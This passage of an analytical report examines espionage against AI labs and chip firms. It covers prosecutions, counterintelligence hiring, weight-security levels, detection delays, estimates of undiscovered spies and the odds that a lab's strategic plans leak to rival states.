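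Several of those cases failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with 148 defendants by December 2021. Only 19 of the cases included charges of trade-secret theft or economic espionage. About 130 of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the 148 had been convicted. Many defendants were abroad or still awaiting trial, so the low share of convictions doesn't mean that juries rejected the other cases.

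The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had not found that bias drove its prosecutions, but he accepted that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and reported in 2023 that 42 per cent were afraid of conducting research. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

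Prosecutors also won convictions in these years. UMC pleaded guilty to theft, and a jury convicted Yanjun Xu partly on the basis of his own messages. In both cases, investigators had evidence of what a particular person or company had done.

### How many spies might work at the labs

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). This is an opinion. A researcher knows how easily he could take something from his own team, but he normally can't see the security department's cases.

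The estimate is not absurd, and it implies less than it seems to. Suppose the two labs have 10,000 employees between them, and each has the same small probability *p* of being a spy, independently of the others. The chance of at least one spy is then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰

This reaches 90 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 4,300, or an average of 2.3 spies. Someone could therefore be that confident and still believe that more than 99.9 per cent of staff are honest.

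If the labs suspected everyone born in China, they would be wrong about almost all of them. Even if 2,000 of the 10,000 employees were born there and all the spies were among them, about 1,998 would be innocent. The spies might also come from elsewhere. The engineer whom a Dutch court convicted of helping someone in Russia was Russian, Alfozan is a Saudi national, and the June bulletin is about the recruitment of Five Eyes nationals.

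Suspicion based on nationality could also make a lab less secure. The Google engineer told his employer about the woman at the gym. A colleague from Shanghai who was approached in a similar way might keep quiet if he thought he would lose his access or his visa for reporting it. He would also have good reason to take a job elsewhere.

### How much help the government can give

A lab that finds a spy needs an agency able to investigate. In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to fight technology theft, and by the end of 2024 it had brought criminal charges in 25 cases. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited by the New York Times. A White House official responded that the administration had taken enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions to protect American technology.

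There are also disputed reports that FBI counterintelligence squads are short of agents. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner released figures showing that nearly a quarter of the FBI's agents were working on immigration enforcement. That could leave fewer for espionage, but the figures don't show how many came from counterintelligence squads. The 2026 cases don't settle the question of a shortage either. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after the recorder was found, but it was OpenAI's staff who found it.

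The administration has promised more help. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, directed agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including help with vetting staff, IANS reported. Help with vetting would be particularly useful, since an agency may know that an applicant's former employer is a front when the lab does not. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and others.

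Military investigators say they are helping firms guard against spies, but some executives call that help one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*. An agency often can't tell a company what it knows without exposing a source. Companies don't always share information either. OpenAI, for example, did not tell the FBI about the 2023 break-in.

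### Former spies on the payroll

The labs have been building their own counterintelligence teams. Ma cites hiring figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries ranged from $200,000 to $500,000.

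These numbers depend on which jobs Revelio counts as counterintelligence. One of Anthropic's open positions was for a threat-intelligence engineer, whose work may involve hackers more than spies inside the company. All three companies have also grown, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Still, Anthropic's hiring more than doubled in a year, and a security consultant told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeded supply. The government may be losing some of the people it needs for its own investigations.

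Senior appointments show the same trend. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

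Anthropic also disclosed in a securities filing that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected this to continue. These attempts had already happened, unlike many of the risks in such filings, where companies list everything they can think of because investors may sue over an omission. The disclosure does not identify the applicants, and they may not have been spies. North Korean IT workers, for example, often apply for remote jobs under false names mainly to earn the salary.

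### Training and tighter access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave their staff advice about spies in 2026. The advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars, IANS reported. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes an OpenAI training session about Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats. Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to the diplomats' hotel rooms, then tried other women and men. Workers at top AI labs also have to use privacy screens on public transport and wipe office whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

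Some companies discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Like suspicion based on nationality, this policy would restrict many honest people and still miss obvious cases, such as married employees who are targeted.

OpenAI has tightened access to its secrets since 2025. That July the Financial Times reported that it was keeping some of its technology on offline computers, using fingerprint scanners to control entry to certain rooms, and blocking outside connections unless staff had approved them. It had also introduced "information tents", which limit knowledge of a project to approved employees. While it was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff could discuss the project in shared office space only with others in the same tent.

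According to Constantin, by November 2026 OpenAI's offices had tented spaces and turnstiles, and its private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas with different access rules. Meta houses its superintelligence laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious activity and document access by employees. It was running while Ding made his uploads, but there may have been little for it to detect, since his job required the documents. False alarms also limit such systems. In the example of 10,000 employees with two or three spies, a system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest staff would produce about 100 innocent suspects. Investigators would have to clear them without treating them as traitors.

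### Where the labs stand on RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposed five levels of security for model weights. Each level should probably stop more capable attackers than the level below it.

| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
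| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states, which it calls level five security, would take years of investment and government help. No frontier lab is publicly known to have reached that level. Anthropic was unusually specific about its defences when it adopted stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. It expected the measures to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes targeting the company specifically.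 That is roughly level three, though it falls short on insiders. Anthropic has hired many more security staff since then, so its defences have probably improved.

AI has also changed what the levels require. RAND described the attackers by the people and money they could call on in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra typically compromised the AI Security Institute's hardest test network for less than a level-one attacker's budget. The test conditions favoured the attacker too much to show that an amateur could now steal from a lab, but a lab probably needs stronger defences to stop a small team than it did two years earlier.

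### Protecting weights and protecting conversations

RAND's security levels concern the protection of model weights. Even if a lab reached the highest level, a hidden microphone could still record its executives discussing their plans. Many of the measures described above do little to protect conversations.

| Measure | Effect on theft of weights | Effect on leaks of conversations |
|---|---|---|
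| Approval by several employees before access | Strong, because one insider can't act alone | None |
| Offline computers and limits on outgoing data | Strong | Little |
| Monitoring of access and transfers | Can reveal bulk copying | Can't detect talk |
| Turnstiles and restricted meeting rooms | Some, if they protect equipment | Keep out many listeners, if the lab enforces them |
| Sweeps for recording devices | None | Strong while the room stays clean |
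| Information tents | Some, if they also limit file access | Strong, because fewer people know |
| Training and vetting | Some | Some |

Limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic adopted for its weights in 2025, protect a model's weights much better than they protect a lab's intentions. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief who could move only a gigabyte a day without setting off an alarm would need 1,000 days to take it. The transcript of an hour-long meeting is about 50 kilobytes, so he could take 20,000 transcripts in a day, or simply remember the main decision without taking any data.

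Anthropic's requirement that several employees authorise access to core datasets has the same limitation. It forces a thief to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague, but it doesn't stop an executive from describing a meeting they attended.

Tents are the most promising measure for protecting conversations because they reduce the number of people who can repeat a secret. They also make a leak easier to investigate, since 12 people are easier to interview than 1,200. But they slow down work that depends on engineers sharing information, and senior leaders may belong to every tent. Rules about who may enter a room are also not enough by themselves, since a camera allegedly filmed Alfozan in the executive conference room, which he had no permission to enter.

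Few of these measures apply to a chief executive's private life. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, told Fortune that companies should teach executives to recognise manipulation and give other people a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. For example, a company could let its head of security take a concern straight to the independent directors. Nvidia's directors apparently learned of Jensen Huang's relationship only after it had ended.

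## What the cases have in common and how far they can be generalised

Nvidia's directors were slow to learn of their chief executive's relationship, and Google took 19 months to find most of Ding's copying, but OpenAI's staff found a hidden recorder in about two days. The comparison below gives the time from the first known act to when the target or an investigator noticed something. Several of these times are limits rather than exact figures.

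| Target | What someone took or sought | Method | Time until discovery | Who discovered it | State link alleged | State link proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI chip and data-centre designs | Engineer's uploads to a personal account | 19 months | Google, after learning of his start-up | Chinese state bodies (charge) | No; judge acquitted him of espionage |
| Micron | Memory-chip process | Departing engineers' files | Under a year, to the search of UMC | UMC's IT staff, then Taiwanese investigators | State-owned Jinhua (charge) | No; judge acquitted Jinhua |
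| Samsung | Memory-chip recipe | Departing engineer's handwritten notes | About 6 years | South Korean investigators, by accident | No government agency named | No |
| ASML and NXP | Production know-how | Employee's downloads | More than 4 years | Unclear | Russia's FSB (prosecutors' allegation) | Only contact with a person in Russia |
| TSMC | 2-nanometre process | Former employee and his ex-colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | None | No |
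| OpenAI, 2023 | Technical details from a staff forum | Break-in | Under 4 months | OpenAI, apparently | None | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Access to staff computers | Phishing | Under a month | An outside source | China-based group (OpenAI's tentative judgement) | No |
| AI policy experts | Email accounts | Impersonation | Under 8 months | Proofpoint | China-aligned group (Proofpoint's judgement) | No |
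| OpenAI, 2026 | Leaders' conversations | Hidden recorder (charge) | 2 days for one device | OpenAI staff | Saudi ties (bail filings) | No |
| Nvidia | Chief executive's knowledge and views | Personal relationship | Unclear | US intelligence, reportedly | MSS (anonymous reports) | No |
| Anthropic and other labs | Models' answers | Fraudulent accounts | Before it ended, in MiniMax's case | The labs | Chinese government awareness (official attribution) | No |

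The two-day figure for the recorder may understate how long OpenAI took to notice. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the chatbot questions about building a recorder began on 24 September, which suggests he had started only days earlier. But cameras had allegedly filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, and prosecutors later disclosed dozens of other recordings. If he began soon after joining OpenAI in July 2025, the company took about 14 months to notice.

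The longest delays in detection involved people whose jobs gave them access to the material. The theft at Google came to light through a conference in Beijing, and the one at Samsung through an unrelated investigation, rather than through either company's own monitoring.

### Insiders, technical files and private gain

Six of the eleven episodes involve current or former employees. One of these, Alfozan's, has not reached trial, and all the convictions come from the other five employee cases. The only outsider publicly known to have broken into a frontier lab is the hacker who read OpenAI's staff forum.

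Part of this imbalance exists because employees are easier for police to identify and arrest. An employee has a home address and a badge record, while a hacker abroad may never be identified or appear in court. The same bias affects larger datasets. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) identified 1,485 spies who targeted the US government or private organisations on American soil between 1990 and 2019. According to the Cato Institute, which published the study, the count leaves out anyone who hacked computers from abroad. The public record therefore supports the claim that insiders are a serious problem more strongly than the claim that they are a bigger problem than hackers.

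Every conviction concerned technical information. The three episodes that centred on conversations or policy plans all became public in 2026, and none has produced a conviction.

Private gain is enough to explain most of the insider thefts, without any government involvement. Ding wanted to run his own company, Samsung's engineers could double their pay in China, and the former TSMC employee was trying to win orders for a toolmaker. But people who spy for governments often have private motives too. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, 67 of whom began in 1990 or later. Of those 67, 78 per cent committed classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government.

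Money was the most common motive among the 67, but it applied to only 28 per cent. About 60 per cent had volunteered. Foreign intelligence services had recruited 60 per cent of the rest, or about 24 per cent of the group. So even among people who mostly dealt with foreign governments, about three-quarters started without being recruited by an intelligence service. A private motive is therefore weak evidence that no state was involved.

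The absence of payment is also weak evidence. The Dutch court acquitted the former ASML engineer of receiving money, but 68 per cent of the recent offenders in Herbig's study were not paid. Some had no chance to be paid, because the authorities intercepted about a quarter of the group before they could pass anything on.

### Why courts found less than officials alleged

In the Google, Micron and ASML cases, officials alleged a stronger link to a foreign state than the courts found. Courts can establish such links when the evidence is good, as they did in two cases that did not concern AI or chips. Yanjun Xu was convicted of economic espionage for China, partly on the evidence of his own messages, and a jury convicted the former Twitter manager Ahmad Abouammo of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia.

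Some gap between allegations and verdicts is unavoidable, because agencies can know more than prosecutors can prove. An acquittal makes a link to a foreign state less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. They presumably thought their evidence against Ding and Jinhua was strong enough to win, but it wasn't. The evidence they could show a jury is probably even weaker in cases where they brought no espionage charge.

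### The spies missing from the record

A case becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody discloses it. OpenAI noticed the 2023 break-in but told neither the public nor the FBI, and the story came out only because two people spoke to a newspaper. If a company quietly dismisses a suspected spy, outsiders may never hear about it.

Researchers who study government spies face the same problem. Taylor and Snow (2010) collected about 40 facts on each American traitor they could find in public sources, and acknowledged that undetected traitors were missing. They also left out foreign agents who had tried to penetrate national security organisations, unless the agents had become US citizens and been caught. That omission would matter a lot in a study of AI labs, which employ many foreign nationals.

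Espionage cases can stay secret even after the spy is detected. PERSEREC, the Defense Department research centre that published Herbig's study, builds its public reports from open sources. Its 2002 report covered 150 cases and said that "government records include more cases of espionage than are described here", according to the History News Network.

The spies whom investigators did catch had often worked for years. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, spied for 20. US government figures for 148 American spies divide them by how long they were active:

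| Length of spying | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted at the first attempt | 27 (37%) | 12 (16%) |
| Less than a year | 14 (19%) | 16 (21%) |
| 1 to 5 years | 18 (25%) | 28 (37%) |
| 5 years or more | 14 (19%) | 19 (25%) |

Civilian spies are the better comparison for lab employees, and 63 per cent of them spied for at least a year. Discovery can take much longer, because some spies stop before anyone suspects them. *Be Aware*, a guide to how spies are caught, cites Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee who was arrested in 1996, 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

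With delays this long, many recent operations would remain undiscovered today, even if investigators eventually caught every spy. Suppose spies began operations at AI labs at a steady rate over the past four years, and each operation comes to light after a delay like the civilians' in the table. If delays are spread evenly within each band, the chance of having been discovered by now is 65 per cent for an operation that began four years ago, 37 per cent for one that began a year ago, and about 18 per cent for one that began last month. The average over all four years is about 45 per cent, so more than half of the operations would still be hidden.

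Labs could do better or worse than this, because they log far more of their employees' activity than a Cold War navy could but lack some of a government's sources. *Be Aware* lists four main ways of detecting spies: reports from American sources inside the foreign intelligence service, routine monitoring, tips from a friend or spouse, and the spies' own mistakes. A company can't normally recruit an agent inside a foreign intelligence service, so it has to rely on the other three unless a government helps.

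In the AI cases, Ding pitched to investors and Alfozan allegedly left a bag unattended, mistakes that a trained officer would probably avoid. The known cases are therefore likely to be clumsier than the undetected ones, and a lab that prepares only for people like Ding will be less ready for a professional.

### When suspicion turns theft into a spy story

The record can also make espionage look more common than it is. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced only theft charges against Ding in March 2024. After the verdict, the department described "a calculated breach of trust" for China's benefit, but only the theft convictions remain. Anyone who stopped following the news in January 2026, the month of the verdict, would probably still count Ding as a convicted spy.

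Officials used similar language about Alfozan. When the charge became public, US Attorney Craig Missakian called it "a matter of national security", according to The Jerusalem Post. A later court filing repeated the concern, although the complaint did not allege spying, as Al-Monitor noted. The headline on Moon's article went further, describing Alfozan as allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government. The same day, the magistrate judge said there was "no spy story" for now. The investigation is still open, so officials may turn out to be right, but many readers will already think of the case as Saudi espionage.

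Suspicion also affects which thefts come to light. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers with ties to China and 1,000 without, and each group includes ten thieves. If the security team watches the first group more closely, it might catch six of the ten thieves there but only two of the ten in the second group. The company might then conclude that ties to China triple the risk of theft, even though the two groups are equally likely to steal.

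In Nowrasteh's data, 184 of the 1,485 people (about 12 per cent) were from China and 583 were born in the United States. The Chinese share is much smaller than in the AI and chip cases. The comparison is limited because a person's birthplace doesn't show which country they were helping, and because China may be unusually interested in AI and chips. The Cato Institute, which generally favours freer immigration, also has a stake in how people read the figures.

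The judge in Ding's case suspected that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved. Prosecutors do bring some cases involving other countries. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a man working in Arizona admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and was sentenced to time served. One example can't show whether prosecutors treat suspects the same whichever country they have ties to.

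### Estimating the hidden cases

A simple calculation shows how much the undetected cases could matter. If a share *d* of all operations becomes publicly known, and *k* operations are known, the expected total is

*k* / *d*

For five known operations, the formula gives:

| Share that becomes known (*d*) | Expected total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 25 | 20 |
| 5% | 100 | 95 |

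Nobody knows *d*, because measuring it would require counting the operations that nobody has found. It combines two chances, that someone discovers an operation and that the discovery becomes public. If investigators or companies find half of all operations and disclose one in five of those, *d* is 10 per cent and five known cases imply 50 in total. The delays in the government spy cases suggest that *d* could easily be below one half for recent operations, but they don't show how low it might be.

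The estimate is also very sensitive to *d* when *d* is small. Lowering *d* from 50 to 45 per cent adds only about one operation to the total, while lowering it from 5 to 4 per cent adds 25. Even if *d* were known to be exactly 5 per cent, chance variation means that five known cases would be reasonably consistent with any total from about 35 to 230.

Another problem is that operations differ in how easy they are to detect. Suppose four of the five known cases were clumsy, of a kind that becomes public 80 per cent of the time, and the fifth was run by professionals, whose operations become public only 2 per cent of the time. That would give an estimated five clumsy operations in total and 50 professional ones. If a court then found that the fifth case was an ordinary thief working for himself, the estimate of professional operations would fall from 50 to zero.

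The number of known cases depends on what counts as one. Herbig found 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, while Nowrasteh counted 1,485 spies from 1990 to 2019. Nowrasteh included foreigners, but the difference still shows the risk of comparing counts that use different definitions. Ten of the eleven AI and chip episodes could count if a break-in by an outsider or any suspicion of foreign benefit is enough, but none counts if a court must have found that a foreign government directed the operation.

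When *k* is zero, the formula gives a total of zero whatever *d* is, which is clearly too confident. A better approach is to ask how many operations could have escaped notice. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of becoming known, the chance that 58 operations all stay hidden is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5 per cent. The absence of a proved case is therefore good evidence against hundreds of such operations, but only weak evidence against a dozen.

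An agency with access to secret cases might be able to estimate how many spies the labs miss by comparing two lists of known spies. If the labs' security teams had found eight spies, and a defector from a foreign intelligence service independently named six, two of whom the labs had already found, then the labs would have caught a third of the spies the defector named. If they had caught the same share of all spies, the total would be 24. But careless spies are more likely to appear on both lists, so this estimate would probably be too low.

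## Whether a lab's strategic intentions could stay secret from rival states

Even if dozens of undetected spies work at AI labs, most of them may never hear the leaders' plans. A spy who copies chip designs from the invented lab learns nothing about its plan to use an unreleased model in March to disable a foreign competitor's data centres. But the competitor's government needs only one source who knows the plan and is willing to pass it on.

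### Why the plan might get out

A handful of executives can decide on the attack, but they need other people to study the competitor's network and reserve computing power for the day. The lab's lawyers and security staff may also ask why this work is being done. Managers can hide the purpose from some of these people, but an engineer who rehearses an attack on a copy of a particular foreign data centre will probably guess it.

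People outside the lab also know things relevant to its plan. If the lab expects retaliation, it will want its own government's protection, so some officials will have to know roughly when to be ready. Government testers may already know what the model can do. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. Investors may hear that the lab expects to be in a much stronger position by the summer, and Nvidia knows what hardware the lab has ordered.

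Each of these people may know very little, but an intelligence service can combine what they say. If a tester says the new model can break into almost anything and an investor says the lab will soon have no serious competitor, the two remarks together would be alarming.

The plan could also leak without an informant. A recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room could pick up the date, or an executive could mention it to a partner at home.

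### The chance of at least one informant

As with spies on a lab's staff, the chance that at least one of *n* people who know the plan informs the rival state is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each person's independent chance of doing so. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 5 per cent for 50 people, 39 per cent for 500 and 99 per cent for 5,000. To keep this chance below 5 per cent, a lab could tell at most 51 people. A lab acting alone might stay within that limit, but a joint plan with an intelligence agency, the White House and the armed forces could easily involve several hundred.

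The chance of an informant also depends on how long people know about the attack. If 1 in 1,000 is a yearly rate, and ten people know for six months while another 190 know for only the last month, the total exposure is about 21 person-years and the chance of an informant is about 2 per cent. If the lab had told all 200 people at the start, the exposure would have been 100 person-years and the chance almost 10 per cent.

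The assumption of independence is doubtful, because people who know the same plan are reacting to the same thing. A plan that could start a war may trouble many of them at once, whereas they may have no wish to tell anyone about a plan they think is routine. Suppose nine plans in ten are routine, with *p* at 1 in 10,000, and one in ten is alarming, with *p* at 91 in 10,000. The average *p* is still 1 in 1,000. Among 500 people, the chance of at least one informant is 5 per cent for a routine plan and 99 per cent for an alarming one. The average across all plans is about 14 per cent, compared with 39 per cent if *p* were 1 in 1,000 for every plan. Leaks are therefore rarer overall but concentrated on the alarming plans, and a secret attack on another country's data centres would surely be one of those.

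A foreign service can also look for the people who know most, or for an assistant who keeps their calendars, rather than wait for a random member of the group to come forward.

### What past leaks suggest about the rate

Nobody has measured *p* for AI labs, but Grimes (2016) offers a rough guide in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper meant to show that popular conspiracy theories involve too many people to be true. He estimated leak rates from three real secrets that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each secret came out.

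| Secret | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

All three rates are well below 1 in 1,000. At the FBI rate, the chance of a leak within a year is about 1 per cent for 50 people, 12 per cent for 500 and 71 per cent for 5,000. At the PRISM rate, the chance for 5,000 people is 2 per cent.

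These rates are probably too low for people who knew the secret. Grimes deliberately favoured the conspirators by counting whole organisations, and 30,000 was the entire staff of the NSA. If only 300 people had known what PRISM did, the same method would have given a rate a hundred times higher, about 4 in 10,000. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that an institution's size has little to do with how many people could find out about a conspiracy inside it.

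But Hagen also objects that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, so the typical leak rate may be lower than those cases suggest.

Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, for example, found out about the NSA's surveillance and disapproved of it. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that these people at least worked for the institutions involved. A lab would therefore have to worry about employees who stumble on its plan as well as those its leaders chose to tell.

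Readers who posted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also criticised Grimes's mathematics, saying it had a basic flaw and overlooked standard statistical methods. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) accepted that his equation was wrong for groups that grow or shrink, but said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant size. The corrected equation adds up the risk over time, much like the person-years above. It still caps expected leaks at one a year, so even a million conspirators would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping their secret for a year. The cap makes almost no difference for groups of 50.

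A bigger difficulty is that Grimes counted leaks to the public, not secret disclosures to foreign governments. Many people who would tell a reporter about wrongdoing would never help a rival state. But a foreign intelligence service can pay its informants, and they may never be caught. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* explains that the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if defectors lose little and gain a lot. By that test, lab employees whose shares would soar if the plan worked have a strong reason to keep quiet, but an employee who expects the plan to cause a war has a strong reason to talk, whatever the personal consequences.

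A rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore a reasonable illustration, but the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. At 1 in 100, even a group of 50 would have a 39 per cent chance of containing an informant.

### How a small group could keep it secret

By the same arithmetic, a careful lab would tell very few people and tell them late. If ten executives make the decision in person, write nothing down and act within four weeks, the total exposure is less than one person-year. At a rate of one informant per 1,000 person-years, the chance of an informant is under 0.1 per cent, so a hidden recorder would be a bigger worry than disloyalty.

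AI may also make such a small group more realistic. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra can now break into a test network on its own, so an attack that once took a team of hackers might take one or two people to launch. The staff who trained the model wouldn't need to know what it was for.

No public case shows a foreign state learning an AI lab's plan. That is weak evidence that labs can keep their plans secret, because many operations probably go undetected, and perhaps no lab has yet had a plan worth much to a rival.

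Temporary secrecy is also often enough. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady, who argues that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, as long as it stays hidden until the conspirators have what they want. Grimes's model counts any exposure as failure, but the lab in the example could still have succeeded even if its plan were widely reported in April.

A rival may also receive a good report and not believe it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how leaders and intelligence services judge an adversary's intentions. Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders often interpret evidence through their own theories and needs, and that they sometimes ignore costly signals, which are actions an adversary would be unlikely to take as a bluff. They pay more attention to vivid information, such as impressions from a private meeting. They also often disregard their own experts,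 who concentrate on matters such as military capability, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. According to a summary of the book, the research used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports covering the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

Suppose a source tells the competitor's government about the March attack. Its analysts take the report seriously because they know the model is capable of such an attack. But the head of government met the lab's chief executive in January and liked him, and so decides that the source is exaggerating and does not act on the warning.

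The comparison is limited because Yarhi-Milo studied judgements about long-term political intentions, and a report of an attack in March is much easier to check against events. Misjudgement can also hurt the lab, because a leader who left the same meeting distrusting the chief executive might believe in an attack that nobody had planned and strike first.

### What spies learned about the atomic bomb

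The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a useful test of both arguments because it was a secret of the highest strategic importance and historians have had 80 years to find out who knew about it.

In 1941 Britain made a highly classified decision to start research on an atomic bomb, and an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. The informant passed on only an intention, since there was no design to steal yet, and doing so probably took no more than a sentence. As the American project took shape, the Soviet spy ring learned of it before the FBI did.

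The Soviets later had sources at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* names four wartime spies there, the last of whom historians confirmed only in September 2019. Klaus Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had helped develop it, according to the laboratory. Another of the spies, David Greenglass, was a machinist and Ethel Rosenberg's brother. The Rosenbergs recruited him after they heard about his posting, according to an archived page from the laboratory.

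Four spies among 4,000 people with useful knowledge would match the rate of 1 in 1,000, and four among 1,000 would be four times that rate. There may also have been undiscovered spies. This espionage took place within the Manhattan Project, a military project whose commander, General Leslie Groves, treated espionage as one of his main concerns.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) notes that the Soviet Union infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but Germany and Japan did not. Japan, the country with the most to gain from a warning, learned little or nothing from spies. The Soviet Union was a wartime ally with sympathisers in Britain and America, some of whom thought it deserved to share the secret. Germany and Japan had far fewer people to approach.

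China has some of the disadvantages that Germany and Japan had, because American labs already treat it as a rival and watch for its agents. But it also has access similar to the Soviet Union's, through trade, universities and a shared research community. The Soviet case therefore seems the better guide to what a capable intelligence service could achieve, although there is no public evidence that China has a source like Fuchs at any lab.

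Early knowledge of the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviets catch up, and they tested their own bomb in 1949, but it didn't enable them to stop the project or get a bomb first. Their four years of warning were less useful than they might have been because they could do nothing against a laboratory in New Mexico, and had little wish to try while they were fighting Germany alongside the United States.

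### What reached the press without spies

A foreign intelligence service can also learn a lab's plans from leaks to the press. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a confidential draft AI safety bill. The draft went to a small number of congressional offices, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Politico published it on 16 October, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Politico cited three anonymous people with knowledge of the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

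Draft bills leak easily because opponents gain from publishing them and a congressional aide who passes one on is unlikely to go to prison. That made the secret highly defectible in Pigden's sense. An attack plan would have fewer readers, and anyone who leaked it would face much harsher penalties.

The leak also shows how hard it is to read intentions from a document. Mowshowitz took the draft as a sign of what Anthropic was willing to accept, but Cimino said it left out some of what the company wanted, partly because certain ideas were too new to put into legal language. After a backlash from AI safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A foreign analyst who stole the draft in September would have had an accurate copy, but the plan changed in October.

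The labs kept a more dangerous subject secret for longer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei dates the private discussions to the summer of 2026 and writes that the secret "held for months". The administration asked the labs to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

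Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. The Information published the first press report, about OpenAI's pause, on 30 November. On 3 December the New York Times reported the NSA's request for a pause (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*). Three days later Reuters cited two sources on rules the agency was still considering, including security clearances for researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work.

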